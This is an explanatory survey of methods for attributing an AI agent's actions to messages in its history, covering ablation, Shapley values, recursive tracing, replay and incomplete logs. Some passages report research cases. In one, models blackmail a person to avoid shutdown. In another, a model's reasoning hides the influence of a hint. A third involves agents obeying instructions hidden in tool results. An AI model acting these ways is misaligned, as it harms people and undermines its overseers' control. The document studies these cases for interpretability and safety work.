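"Context sensitivity" has two meanings in work on attribution. The first is that a model may use a message differently depending on the rest of the history. For example, a customer's "yes, go ahead" makes a cancellation likely if the agent has just asked about cancelling, but has little effect otherwise, so a faithful score for that message should depend on the agent's question. The second, which is a defect, is that a score may change when the model's behaviour has not, for example because the analyst cut the text into smaller pieces or drew another random sample.

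Here, "behaviour" has to include both the recorded output and how the model would respond if any set of messages were removed. The refund example captured this in a table of the action's log-probability for every combination of messages. An edit to the history that changes such a table should usually change the scores too. If the scores change while the table stays the same, the change comes from the attribution method.

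### Two messages that only work together

Suppose message 2 of a history contains the key to a locked database, and in message 5 a user asks the agent to export the customer list. The export call has a log-probability of −2 when both messages are present and −9 otherwise.

| Method | Key | Request | Sum | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each message alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | Is this message enough? |
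| Leave-one-out | 7 | 7 | 14 | How much less likely is the call without this message? |
| Prefix gain | 0 | 7 | 7 | How much did this message add when it arrived? |
| Shapley | 3.5 | 3.5 | 7 | What is a fair share of the total effect? |

The leave-one-out scores add up to 14, twice the effect of the two messages together. Adding them is a mistake because each score is for a separate removal, which would lower the log-probability by 7. A security team that wants to know how it could have prevented the export needs the individual scores, because either withholding the key or blocking the request would have been enough.

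Prefix gain explains why the call became likely at message 5 and not earlier, but it doesn't show that the call also needed the key. Shapley values give each of the two messages 3.5, which adds up to the correct total, but adding or removing one message in this history always changes the log-probability by either 7 or 0.

The quantity behind these differences is the interaction between two units:

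I(i, j) = v(R ∪ {i, j}) − v(R ∪ {i}) − v(R ∪ {j}) + v(R)

Here v is the target's log-probability and R is a set of other units. *IMPACT-VLA* (2026), which studies models that control robots, averages the result of this formula over many random choices of R. For the key and the request, the interaction is −2 + 9 + 9 − 9 = 7. A positive value means the units' combined effect on the log-probability is greater than the sum of their separate effects. The two copies of the insurance fact in the refund history have an interaction of −5.

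With only two messages, the methods differ in which message's score includes the interaction. Let a be the effect of the earlier message alone and b the effect of the later message alone.

| Method | Earlier message | Later message |
|---|---|---|
| Each message alone | a | b |
| Leave-one-out | a + I | b + I |
| Prefix gain | a | b + I |
| Shapley | a + I/2 | b + I/2 |

Shapley values divide each interaction equally among its members, as *InstaSHAP* (2025) explains. Leave-one-out counts the interaction twice, so the sum of its scores is too high when messages need each other and too low when they repeat each other. Setting a = b = 5 and I = −5 gives the refund scores for T and S.

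A negative interaction can mean that one message cancels another rather than repeats it. Suppose the user asks for the export and then withdraws the request. The call's log-probability is −2 with the request alone and −9 with both messages, the withdrawal alone, or neither, so the interaction is −9 + 2 + 9 − 9 = −7. The four log-probabilities distinguish this from repetition, because the call stays likely when a fact is repeated but becomes unlikely when the request is withdrawn.

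Interactions also depend on the other messages. If message 3 repeated the key, removing message 2 from the full history would change nothing, and its interaction with the request would be zero. Without message 3, the interaction would be 7 again. This is a reason to average interactions over many sets of other messages.

Testing one pair of messages in the full history takes four log-probabilities, and leave-one-out already provides three of them. Testing every pair among ten messages therefore takes 45 extra runs. The ten should include messages that score well alone or by prefix gain, because leave-one-out misses exact copies.

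Finding larger groups of interacting words requires a search. *SPEX* (2025) gives the example of a review containing "Her acting never fails to impress", where methods that score words separately credit "never" and "fails" with positive sentiment but miss that they work as a pair. SPEX can find such groups, but it needs about 20,000 model runs for interactions among up to five of 100 units. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces this about tenfold. It masks random parts of the input, fits decision trees to the model's outputs, and extracts the interactions from the trees.

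The shortcut works because when a group of units interacts strongly, smaller groups of the same units usually have strong effects too. The key and the request fit this pattern, since each has an average effect of 3.5 over random contexts. The search could miss two units that interact strongly but whose separate effects average to zero.

On four datasets, including HotpotQA with Llama-3.1-8B and contexts of 64 to 128 sentences, ProxySPEX predicted the effects of new random maskings about 15% to 25% better than LASSO, the linear fit that ContextCite also uses. The linear fit stopped improving as the number of runs grew, which suggests that it was limited by its lack of interaction terms rather than by too little data. But interactions can be small. In the Antarctica example of Cohen-Wang and colleagues, the effect of removing both influential sentences was nearly the sum of the effects of removing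 each one alone. Agent histories probably contain more interactions than encyclopedia articles, because permissions, policies and confirmations often matter only in combination.

### Changing the size of the units

Suppose the request in message 5 has two sentences, one naming the customer list and one asking for an export, and the call needs both sentences and the key. An analyst who scores sentences then has three units instead of two.

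| Method | Key | First sentence | Second sentence | Sum for message 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 7 | 7 | 7 | 14 |
| Prefix gain | 0 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Shapley | 2.33 | 2.33 | 2.33 | 4.67 |

The key's Shapley value has fallen from 3.5 to 2.33 because the analyst split a different message. Its leave-one-out score is still 7, but the leave-one-out scores of the sentences in message 5 now add up to 14, while the whole message scores 7. Only prefix gain gives message 5 the same total before and after the split, because its sum telescopes however finely the analyst cuts the text.

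Under leave-one-out, the scores of a message's sentences add up to the message's score only if the interactions between those sentences cancel out. If a tool result states a booking's insurance status twice, on separate lines, each line could score zero because the other remains when it is removed, while the whole result could score 5. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel found a high correlation between paragraph scores and summed sentence scores, but this doesn't show that the scores add up, because the correlation would be just as high if every sum were half the paragraph's score.

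By contrast, merging units, such as T and S, means that leave-one-out misses fewer repeated facts but shows less precisely where the information is.

Unit size also affects cut-offs. Trinh and colleagues convert positive leave-one-out scores into shares of their total, and count a unit as a source of the response if its share is at least 1/k, where k is the number of units. Suppose five messages score 6, 1.5, 1.5, 1 and 0. The cut-off is 20%, and only the first message passes, with 60%. Splitting the last message into six pieces that each score 0 raises k to ten and lowers the cut-off to 10%, so the first four messages all pass.

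Length normalization makes the rankings depend on the boundaries between units too. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) averages token scores within each sentence. Suppose ten tokens in one sentence of a 100-token message score 1 and the rest score 0. As a single unit, the message averages 0.1 and ranks below a message whose tokens all score 0.3. If the ten tokens form their own unit, they average 1 and rank first.

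Ablation scores usually don't need to be corrected for length, because the drop in log-probability is already the effect of the whole unit. If removing a 2,000-token tool result lowers the log-probability by 4 and removing a ten-token confirmation lowers it by 3, the tool result had more influence. Dividing by length would give 0.002 and 0.3 per token and reverse the ranking. The per-token ranking is useful for deciding what to keep in a shortened prompt, where every token takes up space.

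Tang and colleagues compared words and sentences as units on 122 targets from two collections of agent conversations, using Llama-3.1-8B. Sentences worked better for plain attention averaging and for AT2, probably because one token with a very high attention weight can dominate the score of a single word but not of a whole sentence. For AttnTrace, smaller units give finer control over what each random subset contains, but using words was impractical because the number of runs grows with the number of units.

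Citations show a similar dependence, although they identify text that supports a claim rather than text that influenced the model's output. *Are Finer Citations Always Better?* (2026) found that the best size for a cited passage varied with the span of text that the claim depended on. A benchmark that fixed one size could rank models incorrectly.

### Position and length

In 2023, Nelson Liu and colleagues reported that models used information in the middle of a long context less reliably than information at either end. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) reanalysed their published data to separate the effect of position from that of length. Accuracy hardly changed between 10 and 30 documents when the relevant passage stayed first, but it changed more when the passage was moved to different positions among 20 documents. The result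 covers one model and contexts that are short by current standards.

*Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including four that were recent in May 2026. Each test put a school mathematics problem at the end or in the middle of a long context and filled the rest with solved problems, unanswered problems or unrelated prose. Each condition had 50 problems, so differences of a few percentage points mean little. The table shows accuracy at both positions for the four recent models and one older model, MiMo-v2-Flash.

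| Model | Solved problems, 64,000 tokens | Unanswered problems, 8,000 tokens | Copies in both places, 8,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-v2-Flash | 96% → 8% | 98% → 22% | 98% |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 100% → 68% | 100% → 44% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% → 96% | 100% → 68% | 96% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 94% → 96% | 98% → 78% | 98% |
| GLM-5.1 | 96% → 98% | 100% → 64% | 96% |

Three of the four recent models handled the solved problems well even at 64,000 tokens, but unanswered problems still caused large losses in all four. Zhang and colleagues tested unrelated prose only on the five older models, and it had almost no effect on three of them at any length. Among those five models, 76% of the wrong answers in the middle position matched the answer to a surrounding problem, compared with 22% at the end. The models may therefore have been solving the wrong problem, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge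 that they can't fully separate the effect of position from this distraction.

The last column matters for attribution. With MiMo-v2-Flash, removing the middle copy leaves accuracy at 98%, while removing the end copy lowers it to 22%. Leave-one-out would therefore give credit to the end copy and none to the middle copy, although their wording is the same. This result would be faithful, because the model depends more on the end copy. Unlike T and S in the refund table, copies in a real history may not be interchangeable.

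Accuracy isn't always lowest in the middle of the context either. On *MGAL* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, it was lowest there for tasks about words and paragraphs, but most models did best there when restoring a missing sentence. *MGAL* attributes this to shallow cues in the wording. Even where accuracy does dip, an analyst shouldn't skip the middle of a history, because a model may still have used text that is hard to use, as *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) points out.

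Attribution methods add their own position effects. In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) trained ten copies each of BERT and ModernBERT to classify random sequences of 20 tokens with random labels, so that no position carried any information. They recorded which position each of six methods ranked first, then measured how far this distribution was from an even one, on a scale from 0 to 1. For sequences of full stops and commas, the distance was 0.53 and 0.66 with the plain gradient, but 0.11 and 0.16 with integrated gradients. On ModernBERT, the plain gradient strongly favoured the first token.

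Some of this may come from the models, which could be more sensitive at certain positions. But the methods disagreed when explaining the same models, so at least part of it comes from the methods. Two common faithfulness tests, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, did not detect the problem. Their scores were close to zero for every method because the models had learned nothing from the input. Both models are small classifiers that read text in both directions, so the numbers don't transfer directly to models that write text.

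*Jacobian Scopes* (2026) reports that integrated gradients gave too much weight to early tokens and obscured the decisive word, "Columbia", in one example. Near a baseline of zero vectors, the inputs resemble nothing from training and the gradients are large, so the steps near the baseline dominate the average. One example can't outweigh the good results of integrated gradients in the tests by Jantsch and colleagues, although those tests also used zero vectors. An analyst can check for excess weight on early tokens by inserting the same irrelevant sentence at several points in the history. The sentence should score close to zero at every point.

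### Scores that move while the output stays the same

A natural way to test whether attribution scores are stable is to change the input slightly, keep only the cases where the output stays the same, and compare the scores. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) does this with duplicated, paraphrased and reordered text, and counts any change in the scores as instability.

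That criterion is too strict. In the refund history, adding S to P and T leaves the call's log-probability at exactly −2, but T's leave-one-out score falls from 5 to 0. The score should change because the model no longer depends on T.

Sengupta and colleagues' own results show the same tension. They propose a score called RISE, which credits a unit only with information that the rest of the context doesn't supply. On 20 reading-comprehension examples, the rank correlation between scores before and after the changes was 0.31 for RISE, 0.68 for attention and 0.81 for a removal-based method. They defend RISE's low correlation by arguing that credit should move away from repeated text. This is reasonable, but attention also did better than RISE on their measure of how duplication splits credit (0.29 against 0.50, where lower is better). In a second test, on 30 examples with GPT-2, RISE and removal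 of one unit gave identical results. The experiments therefore provide little support for RISE, but they illustrate why stability is a poor goal by itself, since even a method that always ranked messages alphabetically would be stable under most changes.

Other measurements of paraphrase and small edits also find large shifts:

- *Beyond Unsafe Detection* (2026) scores the turns of conversations that end in a safety failure. After a paraphrase of each user turn, with the assistant's turns unchanged, the rank correlation with the original scores averaged 0.419. The rate of false attributions in conversations with no annotated evidence barely moved, from 26.6% to 27.0%.
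- *Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE* (2025) compared the sets of important tokens before and after small, irrelevant changes to ten prompts. The overlap, measured as shared tokens divided by all tokens in either set, was 0.62 for GPT-3.5, 0.45 for a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and 0.44 for Claude 2.1. With sets of equal size, 0.45 means that about 62% of the tokens stayed the same.
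- *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition* (2026) measured the consistency of SHAP explanations for three small classifiers. It was lower after paraphrasing in all 12 comparisons, for example falling from 0.110 to 0.095 for BERT on one test set.

Each of these figures could reflect a change in the model's behaviour or a defect in the scores. For example, a paraphrase can weaken a request, which may lead the model to rely more on other turns. A stricter test would rerun a few removals on both versions of the text and compare the scores only where the removals have similar effects in both.

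The effect of the baseline is easier to judge, because the model and the input stay the same. In tests on 500 images, *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) found that ordinary integrated gradients had a quality score of 0.156 with a black image as the baseline, 0.272 with an average colour and 0.304 with a blurred copy. For text, *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) lists four options: zero vectors, mask tokens, padding tokens and the average embedding.

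No baseline is clearly neutral for most language models. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses a mask token because its model learned to fill in masked tokens at every position, so the mask represents missing information. Models that generate text from left to right never learned to treat zero vectors or padding as missing information. An analyst who uses integrated gradients on such a model should try at least two baselines and distrust any ranking that only one of them supports.

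Scores can also change because of random sampling. In the database example, whichever message comes second in a random order gets the full 7. With 20 orders, the key's estimated Shapley value has a standard error of 0.8 around its true value of 3.5. The two messages' true values are tied, but in 82% of 20-order runs, one would rank above the other by chance. Leave-one-out and prefix gain have no sampling error when they use log-probabilities, though their scores may still show small numerical differences.

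If the analyst can only sample text, the model's own randomness adds to the error. *llmSHAP* (2025) compares two ways to handle this when estimating Shapley values. Storing one output for each subset and reusing it is faster and guarantees the scores keep their formal properties, but it makes the model look less random than it is. Sampling each subset repeatedly gives steadier estimates of the average effect but requires more runs.

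## Messages the agent wrote itself, and what the record leaves out

A document usually exists before the model reads it, so deleting one paragraph doesn't change the others. But the messages in an agent history respond to one another. For example, an agent writes a summary because a tool returned something to summarize, and a customer answers because the agent asked a question. If an analyst deletes an early message but keeps all the later ones, those still reflect its effects.

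### Direct and total effects

In the refund example, the agent's summary S repeats the insurance fact from the tool result T, so deleting T alone doesn't change the log-probability, and T's direct effect is 0. If the agent instead runs again without T from the point where T would have arrived, it has no source for the insurance fact. The new history then contains the policy P but neither copy of that fact, so the log-probability is −7 and T's total effect is 5.

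Let S(T) be the summary the agent writes after reading T, and S(∅) the one it writes without T. Then

direct effect = log p(y | P, T, S(T)) − log p(y | P, S(T)) = −2 − (−2) = 0

total effect = log p(y | P, T, S(T)) − log p(y | P, S(∅)) = −2 − (−7) = 5

The direct effect shows whether the agent still needed to see the message when it acted. T's direct effect is 0, so someone shortening the context to save money could safely drop it. The total effect shows whether the agent would have acted differently if the tool had never supplied the fact. Someone investigating a faulty database needs the total effect, because if T was wrong and led to a mistaken refund, the direct effect of 0 would suggest that the tool played no part.

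T's prefix gain is also 5, but prefix gain and total effect differ when a message contributes by changing what the agent does next. Suppose a tool result doesn't mention refunds but leads the agent to open a second record that does. The first result's prefix gain could be close to zero, while its total effect would include everything the second record contributed.

Actions also change things outside the text. If an agent cancels the wrong flight, deleting the cancellation from its history doesn't restore the booking. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, point out that editing only the history measures the effect of what the agent is shown, with the world left as it is now. To measure the total effect, the analyst has to restart before the event or repair both the history and the world. They cite a coding benchmark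 on which agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when each task began from a correct repository, but 36.5% when they inherited the results of their earlier work.

### Tracing a restatement back to its source

Tang and colleagues call the failure in T's case provenance collapse. An original source gets little credit because the agent has already worked its content into a later message, and the model reads it from there. Their method, Tokengeist, first explains the target and then explains the messages that it found:

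1. Score every sentence before the target with an ordinary attribution method, and give each message the score of its best sentence.
2. Select the three highest-scoring messages.
3. Stop at any message that came from the user or the system.
4. If the agent wrote the message, make the whole message the new target and repeat, using only the text before it.
5. If the message is a tool result, follow a fixed link to the agent's message that called the tool, and continue from there.
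6. At the end, discard links that score below 85% of the strongest link from the same message.

The trace follows at most eight links in a row. In the travel-insurance case, it went past the cancellation notice to the customer's health reason. It also followed the chain of lookups behind the insurance field back to the message where the customer gave a user ID.

The paper tests the method on a new benchmark of 3,970 targets from 685 conversations, with a reference graph linking each target to its sources. The conversations come from two existing collections, ConFETTI and TauBench. The longest path from a target to a source averages 3.6 links in ConFETTI and 6.9 in TauBench, and the deepest has 17. Source recall is the share of the original sources in the graph that a method reaches. Edge F1 combines precision and recall over the links between messages, so it also penalizes incorrect links.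 The table gives percentages averaged over four attributing models.

| Scorer and method | ConFETTI, Edge F1 | ConFETTI, source recall | TauBench, Edge F1 | TauBench, source recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attention, single pass | 38.4 | 33.7 | 18.8 | 15.4 |
| With the fixed tool link | 56.7 | 52.0 | 30.4 | 16.2 |
| Full recursion | 70.3 | 91.9 | 52.5 | 86.9 |
| AttnTrace, single pass | 24.5 | 46.8 | 11.8 | 28.1 |
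| With the fixed tool link | 34.2 | 60.7 | 14.6 | 32.1 |
| Full recursion | 42.5 | 86.6 | 20.8 | 64.8 |

The paper's headline increase in source recall, from 11–38% to 82–94%, matches the results for average attention. Other scorers also improved for every model, but not always by as much. With AttnTrace on Phi-4-mini, source recall on TauBench rose only from 27.7% to 38.3%.

A method that returned every user message would have high source recall, so recall alone does not show whether a method is precise. Node F1, which penalizes extra messages, rose from 44.3 to 81.4 on ConFETTI with average attention on Llama-3.1-8B, and from 24.4 to 67.8 on TauBench. The trace therefore does not simply return everything the customer wrote.

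The middle rows of the table separate the fixed tool link from the recursion. The link accounts for about a third of the gain in Edge F1 on TauBench and slightly more than half on ConFETTI. It adds at most 4 points to source recall on TauBench and 14 to 18 on ConFETTI. Recursion accounts for most of the gain in source recall on both.

Tang and colleagues also ran the trace with text similarity as the scorer, which uses nothing from inside a language model. Source recall on TauBench rose from 39.8% to 76.5%, but Edge F1 rose only from 10.3 to 14.7. Working backwards can reach many of the sources even with a poor scorer, but finding the right route takes a better one. The improvement from recursion doesn't depend on attention. With ContextCite, which measures the effects of removing parts of the context, recursion raised Edge F1 from 38.1 to 65.8 on ConFETTI and from 17.1 to 48.6 on TauBench.

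Tang and colleagues attribute the failure of a single pass more to the number of links between source and target than to distance, but their figures suggest that both matter. On TauBench, a single pass with average attention found 59.1% of sources that were one link and at most four messages away. That fell to 21.0% for sources at the same distance but two or three links away, and to 18.6% for sources one link away with at least ten messages in between. Recovery was near zero for sources four or more links away within four messages, but Tang and colleagues call that group too small to interpret.

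The trace can also show where an error began. In one conversation, a user asks to cancel a flight and a hotel, then says to cancel only the hotel. The agent cancels the flight anyway. The reference graph links the false step to the original request, because the agent acted on that request and ignored the correction. With average attention, recursion raised the F1 score for finding the misleading source from 0.155 to 0.657 on targets with such errors. It did not improve the finding of evidence that should have prevented the error.

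### What the trace establishes

Language models produced the reference graphs. GPT-5.4 chose the targets, four models independently drew graphs for them, and a vote selected one graph for nearly every target. Three of the researchers reviewed 100 of GPT-5.4's early graphs and accepted 95. The instructions told the models to include an earlier message only if the later one would be wrong or incomplete without it, but the models judged this by reading. Because the tests never rerun the agent with a source removed, high scores show agreement with a careful reader but don't establish that the sources influenced the agent.

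The trace can also drift, because after the first step it explains a whole message, including parts unrelated to the target. If S also recorded the customer's seat preference, the trace from the refund could lead to the message about seats.

The recursion also depends on its first set of scores. In the refund example, leave-one-out gives P a score of 2 and gives T and S scores of 0. The 85% rule then keeps only P and drops the insurance fact before the recursion can help. The first step needs a scorer that gives some credit to repeated facts, as attention and ContextCite do.

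All four attributing models had roughly 8 billion parameters or fewer, and on TauBench they were proxies for GPT-4.1, which had written the agent's messages. To check whether this mattered, Tang and colleagues had two of the small models rewrite those messages, keeping the customer's messages and tool results as recorded. The models reproduced only 44% to 51% of the tool calls. Among targets whose whole path survived the rewriting, recursion raised Llama's Edge F1 from 52.5 to 83.0 on ConFETTI and from 32.1 to 58.7 on TauBench. These paths were shorter than average, so the check provides less evidence about long chains.

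Following three branches at each of eight steps would require thousands of scoring calls in the worst case, but the method never scores the same message twice, so the number of calls can't exceed the number of messages the agent wrote. The traces were small in practice, and a target took about 1.2 seconds on TauBench with average attention. One forward pass over the history could in principle supply the attention scores for every step, because later text can't change how the model attended at an earlier message. ContextCite needs new ablations at every step and took 70 seconds per target.

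### The same problem inside one response

A model may write many sentences of reasoning before it answers, and these can hide the prompt's influence on the answer, just as S hides T. Most attribution methods score how much the answer depends directly on each prompt sentence and ignore its dependence on the reasoning. CAGE, the method in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, includes both and passes the credit given to the reasoning back to the prompt sentences that influenced it.

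For each sentence the model wrote, CAGE scores all the earlier sentences, sets negative scores to zero, and divides by the total so that the weights sum to 1. If A(i, j) is the weight of sentence j in explaining sentence i, then j's full influence on i is

Y(i, j) = A(i, j) + Σₖ A(i, k) · Y(k, j)

where k runs over the sentences between them. This adds up the influence along every path from j to i.

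The same arithmetic applies to the refund history. Suppose the refund call has weights of 0.2 for P, 0.1 for T and 0.7 for S, and S has weights of 0.1 for P and 0.9 for T. T's full influence is 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.73, and P's is 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.27. Counting only the direct weights would rank P above T.

The CAGE paper combines its method with five existing scorers and tests it on four Llama and Qwen models. The tasks involved listing facts, solving arithmetic problems or answering questions from several pieces of text. When prompt sentences were deleted to test the scores, CAGE did better than its underlying scorer in all 120 comparisons, by 11% to 16% on average depending on the set of tests. Some differences were tiny, such as 0.184 against 0.185, and each pair of measures came from the same kind of deletion. The consistency is still good evidence that dependence between generated sentences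 matters.

The average gain of 40% in the abstract comes from a different test, which measures whether a method spreads credit fairly evenly over the original sentences of an arithmetic problem when irrelevant sentences are mixed in. This is closer to measuring plausibility than faithfulness, because a model doesn't have to rely equally on every sentence in a problem.

CAGE's formula assumes that influence passes along each path in fixed proportions. It also discards evidence against an output, so a customer's withdrawn request could disappear from the explanation. The researchers found that keeping negative scores could flip the signs and make the totals grow out of control as credit passed from sentence to sentence. Neither CAGE nor Tokengeist generates the alternative history, so both infer indirect influence from the recorded one.

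### Resampling a line of reasoning

To measure a total effect, the analyst has to have the model regenerate the rest of the text. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) did this in *Thought Anchors* with a 14-billion-parameter model and ten hard mathematics questions. They took one correct and one incorrect solution to each question, which averaged 144 sentences. For each sentence, they generated 100 continuations that kept it and 100 that replaced it with a newly sampled one, then compared the final answers. They counted only replacements with a different meaning, because substituting a paraphrase is a weak test of whether the sentence mattered.

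A method that needs less compute than resampling interrupts the model after each sentence and forces it to answer. This method ranked calculations as most important, whereas resampling gave more weight to sentences that set out a plan or reversed an earlier step. A calculation may be necessary for the answer and still have a small total effect, because once the plan is in place the model would do the calculation anyway.

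Bogdan and colleagues also estimated direct effects between sentences by blocking attention to one sentence and measuring the change in later ones. These estimates had an average rank correlation of 0.20 with the resampling results, rising to 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. An analyst therefore can't substitute one method for the other. The low correlation doesn't show that either is wrong, since they measure different effects and resampling is noisy.

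A model may also restate an idea after it is removed. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) kept resampling until a sentence's content stayed out of everything that followed, and counted the attempts. They tested four models in a scenario where a model blackmails someone to avoid being shut down. Statements such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" disappeared after about one to four attempts, and removing them hardly changed the decision. Removing sentences that planned the blackmail had larger effects. The first method, which let removed content return, had shown little difference between the two kinds of sentence.

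An agent can recover a fact in the same way. If T is missing, the agent may repeat the lookup and get the same result, in which case T's total effect would be close to zero. That value is correct for the one message, but the refund may still depend on the booking being insured. Testing the fact itself would require every lookup in the new run to return the opposite result.

Macar and colleagues also found that replacement sentences they wrote by hand or took from other contexts usually had little effect on whether the model chose blackmail, while sentences with a similar meaning that the model itself produced at that point had much larger effects, sometimes eliminating the behaviour. So if editing a message has little effect, that may be because the edit fits the context badly, not because the original was unimportant.

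### Replaying an agent

Replay applies the same idea to a whole agent. The analyst restores the agent and its tools to an earlier point, changes one message or redraws one action, and lets the agent continue. The analyst runs the changed and unchanged versions many times and compares how often each leads to the outcome in question, such as a refund. Counting outcomes works even if a new run never reaches the point where the recorded call would fit.

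The unchanged version is essential as a baseline. Suppose an agent greets a customer, decides whether to issue a refund, and carries out the decision. It makes the wrong decision 40% of the time, including in the recorded run. Redrawing the greeting also redraws the decision, so the failure rate drops from the recorded 100% to 40%, and the greeting seems to have a 60-point effect, as large as the decision's. But rerunning the agent with the original greeting also gives 40%, so the greeting made no difference.

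*Causal Agent Replay* handles this problem by redrawing each step in turn and attributing the outcome to the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero. In the example, that step is the decision. But the result depends on the number of runs, since more data may make a small effect at a later step detectable and shift the attribution to that step. The paper tests its method only on small simulated processes with known causes. When two steps had to fail together, its Shapley estimates for them were 0.44 and 0.45, close to the correct equal split.

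Sampling noise is substantial even with many runs. If a refund occurs in 60 of 100 unchanged runs and 45 of 100 changed ones, the difference is 15 points, with a 95% interval from about 1 to 29. Relying on a single success is even less reliable. *CausalFlow* (2026) tries several corrections to a step and holds the step responsible if at least one turns failure into success. If the agent's later choices are random and it succeeds 20% of the time anyway, five useless corrections would produce at least one success in 67% of cases.

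Restoring the tools is harder than restoring the text. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes failed at random, then compared restored runs with the original continuation. They used a fixed script instead of a language model, so the agent couldn't cause differences. Five restored copies agreed with one another in all 24 states, but they differed from the original in 9 states when the tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 states when they failed 20% of the time. The saved states had omitted the position in the random number sequence, and restoring it removed every difference.

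The final grade was the same in every case, so comparing only final results would have missed the problem. The test doesn't show how much such differences would change a real agent's decisions. Pakhomov and Nijkamp recommend that anyone reporting a replay first replay the unedited history and publish how well the result matches the original. None of the papers on replay methods that they reviewed, including *Causal Agent Replay*, reported this measurement.

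Replay can also test whether it matters who seems to have written a message. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment that moved wrong claims, without changing the wording, from a model's own reasoning into messages from a user, a tool or a memory. The model explicitly corrected the claims 23 to 93 percentage points more often after the move. The same words can therefore have a different effect when they seem to be the agent's own.

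Cost limits how often anyone can replay a history. For a history of 200 messages, 20 runs from every message would produce about 400,000 new messages, including tool results and customers' replies. Real tools may send emails or move money, so *Causal Agent Replay* uses mock tools. Someone also has to simulate the customer if the agent asks a new question. Replay is therefore more practical for testing a few messages that a cheaper method has ranked highly. Stopping each run early also saves money, but it could miss a later recovery. The TraceElephant benchmark, for example, stops after three further steps.

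### When a cause is missing from the record

All of these methods start from a log, which may not contain everything the model read. The table shows the leave-one-out scores in the refund example when the log lacks one of the three messages.

| Missing from the log | P | T | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| T | 2 | – | 5 |
| S | 2 | 5 | – |
| P | – | 0 | 0 |

When T is missing, S gets the credit for the fact they share. Whether this is an error depends on what the agent saw. If the agent software had already removed T to save space, S did have a direct effect of 5. If the agent read both messages and T is missing only from the log, the correct score for S is 0.

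Agent software often replaces old messages with a summary when the context becomes too long. This can lead to the opposite mistake, because the log may keep originals that the agent could no longer read. An attribution method run on that log could give T direct credit for an action the agent took from the summary alone. The history should include the summary as a separate message, and tracing the summary back to the originals is a second step.

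The row without S resembles a case where the provider withholds the model's reasoning. T gets 5, which happens to equal its total effect, because the log no longer contains the restatement that hid that effect. This works only if the hidden text merely passed on facts from the log. If it contained a guess or a new plan, the method would credit that to whichever visible message made the same action more likely.

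Losing P leaves the other two scores at 0, but it changes any scores expressed as shares. With Shapley values, T and S each have 36% of the total when P is present and 50% when it isn't. Attention weights and CAGE's scores also add up to a fixed total, so a missing cause increases the share of what remains.

An incomplete log can also make a real cause score zero. In the database example, the agent needed both a key and a request to export the customer list. If the key came from a memory store that the log doesn't include, the export is equally unlikely with and without the request, so the request scores zero. Qian and colleagues traced the unrequested refund to a stored memory of highly rated refunds. If that memory were missing from the log, the customer's question about a late shipment would look like a likely cause.

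Text added by the agent software can matter just as much. Tang and colleagues compared the attention that Llama-3.1-8B used while writing 36 messages with the attention they recomputed from the finished text. With the original system prompt, the two gave the same ranking of sources every time. Without it, the three highest-ranked sources matched in only one of the 36 cases. The TauBench conversations in their benchmark also leave out the airline's or shop's policy, so the instructions for the reference graphs treat claims that restate the policy as having no traceable source, although the agent had read it.

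An agent's own messages can reflect an influence that is missing from the record. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a professor's opinion that the answer was B. For each of 40 questions on which the hint had worked, they selected a line of reasoning that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then copied the reasoning, a sentence at a time, into a prompt without the hint and let the model continue. The more sentences they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. Usually, no single sentence accounted for the shift. An analyst who had only the prompt without the hint would correctly find that the reasoning influenced the answer, but could not trace that reasoning back to the hint.

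A recorded action that has a very low probability given the log is a sign that the log may be incomplete. If the model that acted assigns a refund a log-probability of −9, the log is probably missing something, although sampling occasionally produces unlikely actions. This check is less useful with a proxy model, which may assign different probabilities even when the log is complete. It also misses smaller gaps. With P missing, the refund still has a log-probability of −4, or a probability of 1.8%, which wouldn't be unusual for a long tool call. Saving the exact input to every model call would prevent most of these gaps, but not those left by reasoning that the provider withholds.

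## How the methods compare on recorded agent histories

Two benchmarks from August and September 2026 compare attribution methods on more than a thousand recorded agent histories each. In both, a language model read the histories and labeled the message each action came from, and models or people then checked the labels. Neither benchmark reruns an agent without that message, so both measure how well a method agrees with labels based on the visible history, not effects inside the model that acted.

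### One labelled cause per history

Chen and colleagues labelled 1,351 histories from three collections of agent tests. In AgentDojo, attackers hide instructions in the data that an agent's tools return. Agent3Sigma Stage tests agents over several turns of conversation, and Agent3Sigma Canary gives them real tools and files. The targets are 409 actions that carry out the user's task, 532 unsafe actions and 410 refusals. Histories with task actions average about 7 components, those with unsafe actions in Stage average 22, and the longest has 97.

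Every history has exactly one labelled root cause. When a tool result contains a hidden instruction, the cause is that result if the agent obeys the instruction, or the user's request if the agent ignores it and does its job. Software checks that each label points to an earlier component, a language model checks whether the label makes sense, and labels that fail go back to a model for repair. The paper also mentions human review but gives no rate of agreement, and it acknowledges that some histories have other plausible explanations.

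The table shows Hit@1, the share of histories in which a method ranks the labelled cause first. The last column, calculated from the paper's counts, is the score for always choosing the message just before the action.

| Action | Leave-one-out | Prefix gain | Always the last message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying out the task | 0.372 | 0.621 | 0.286 |
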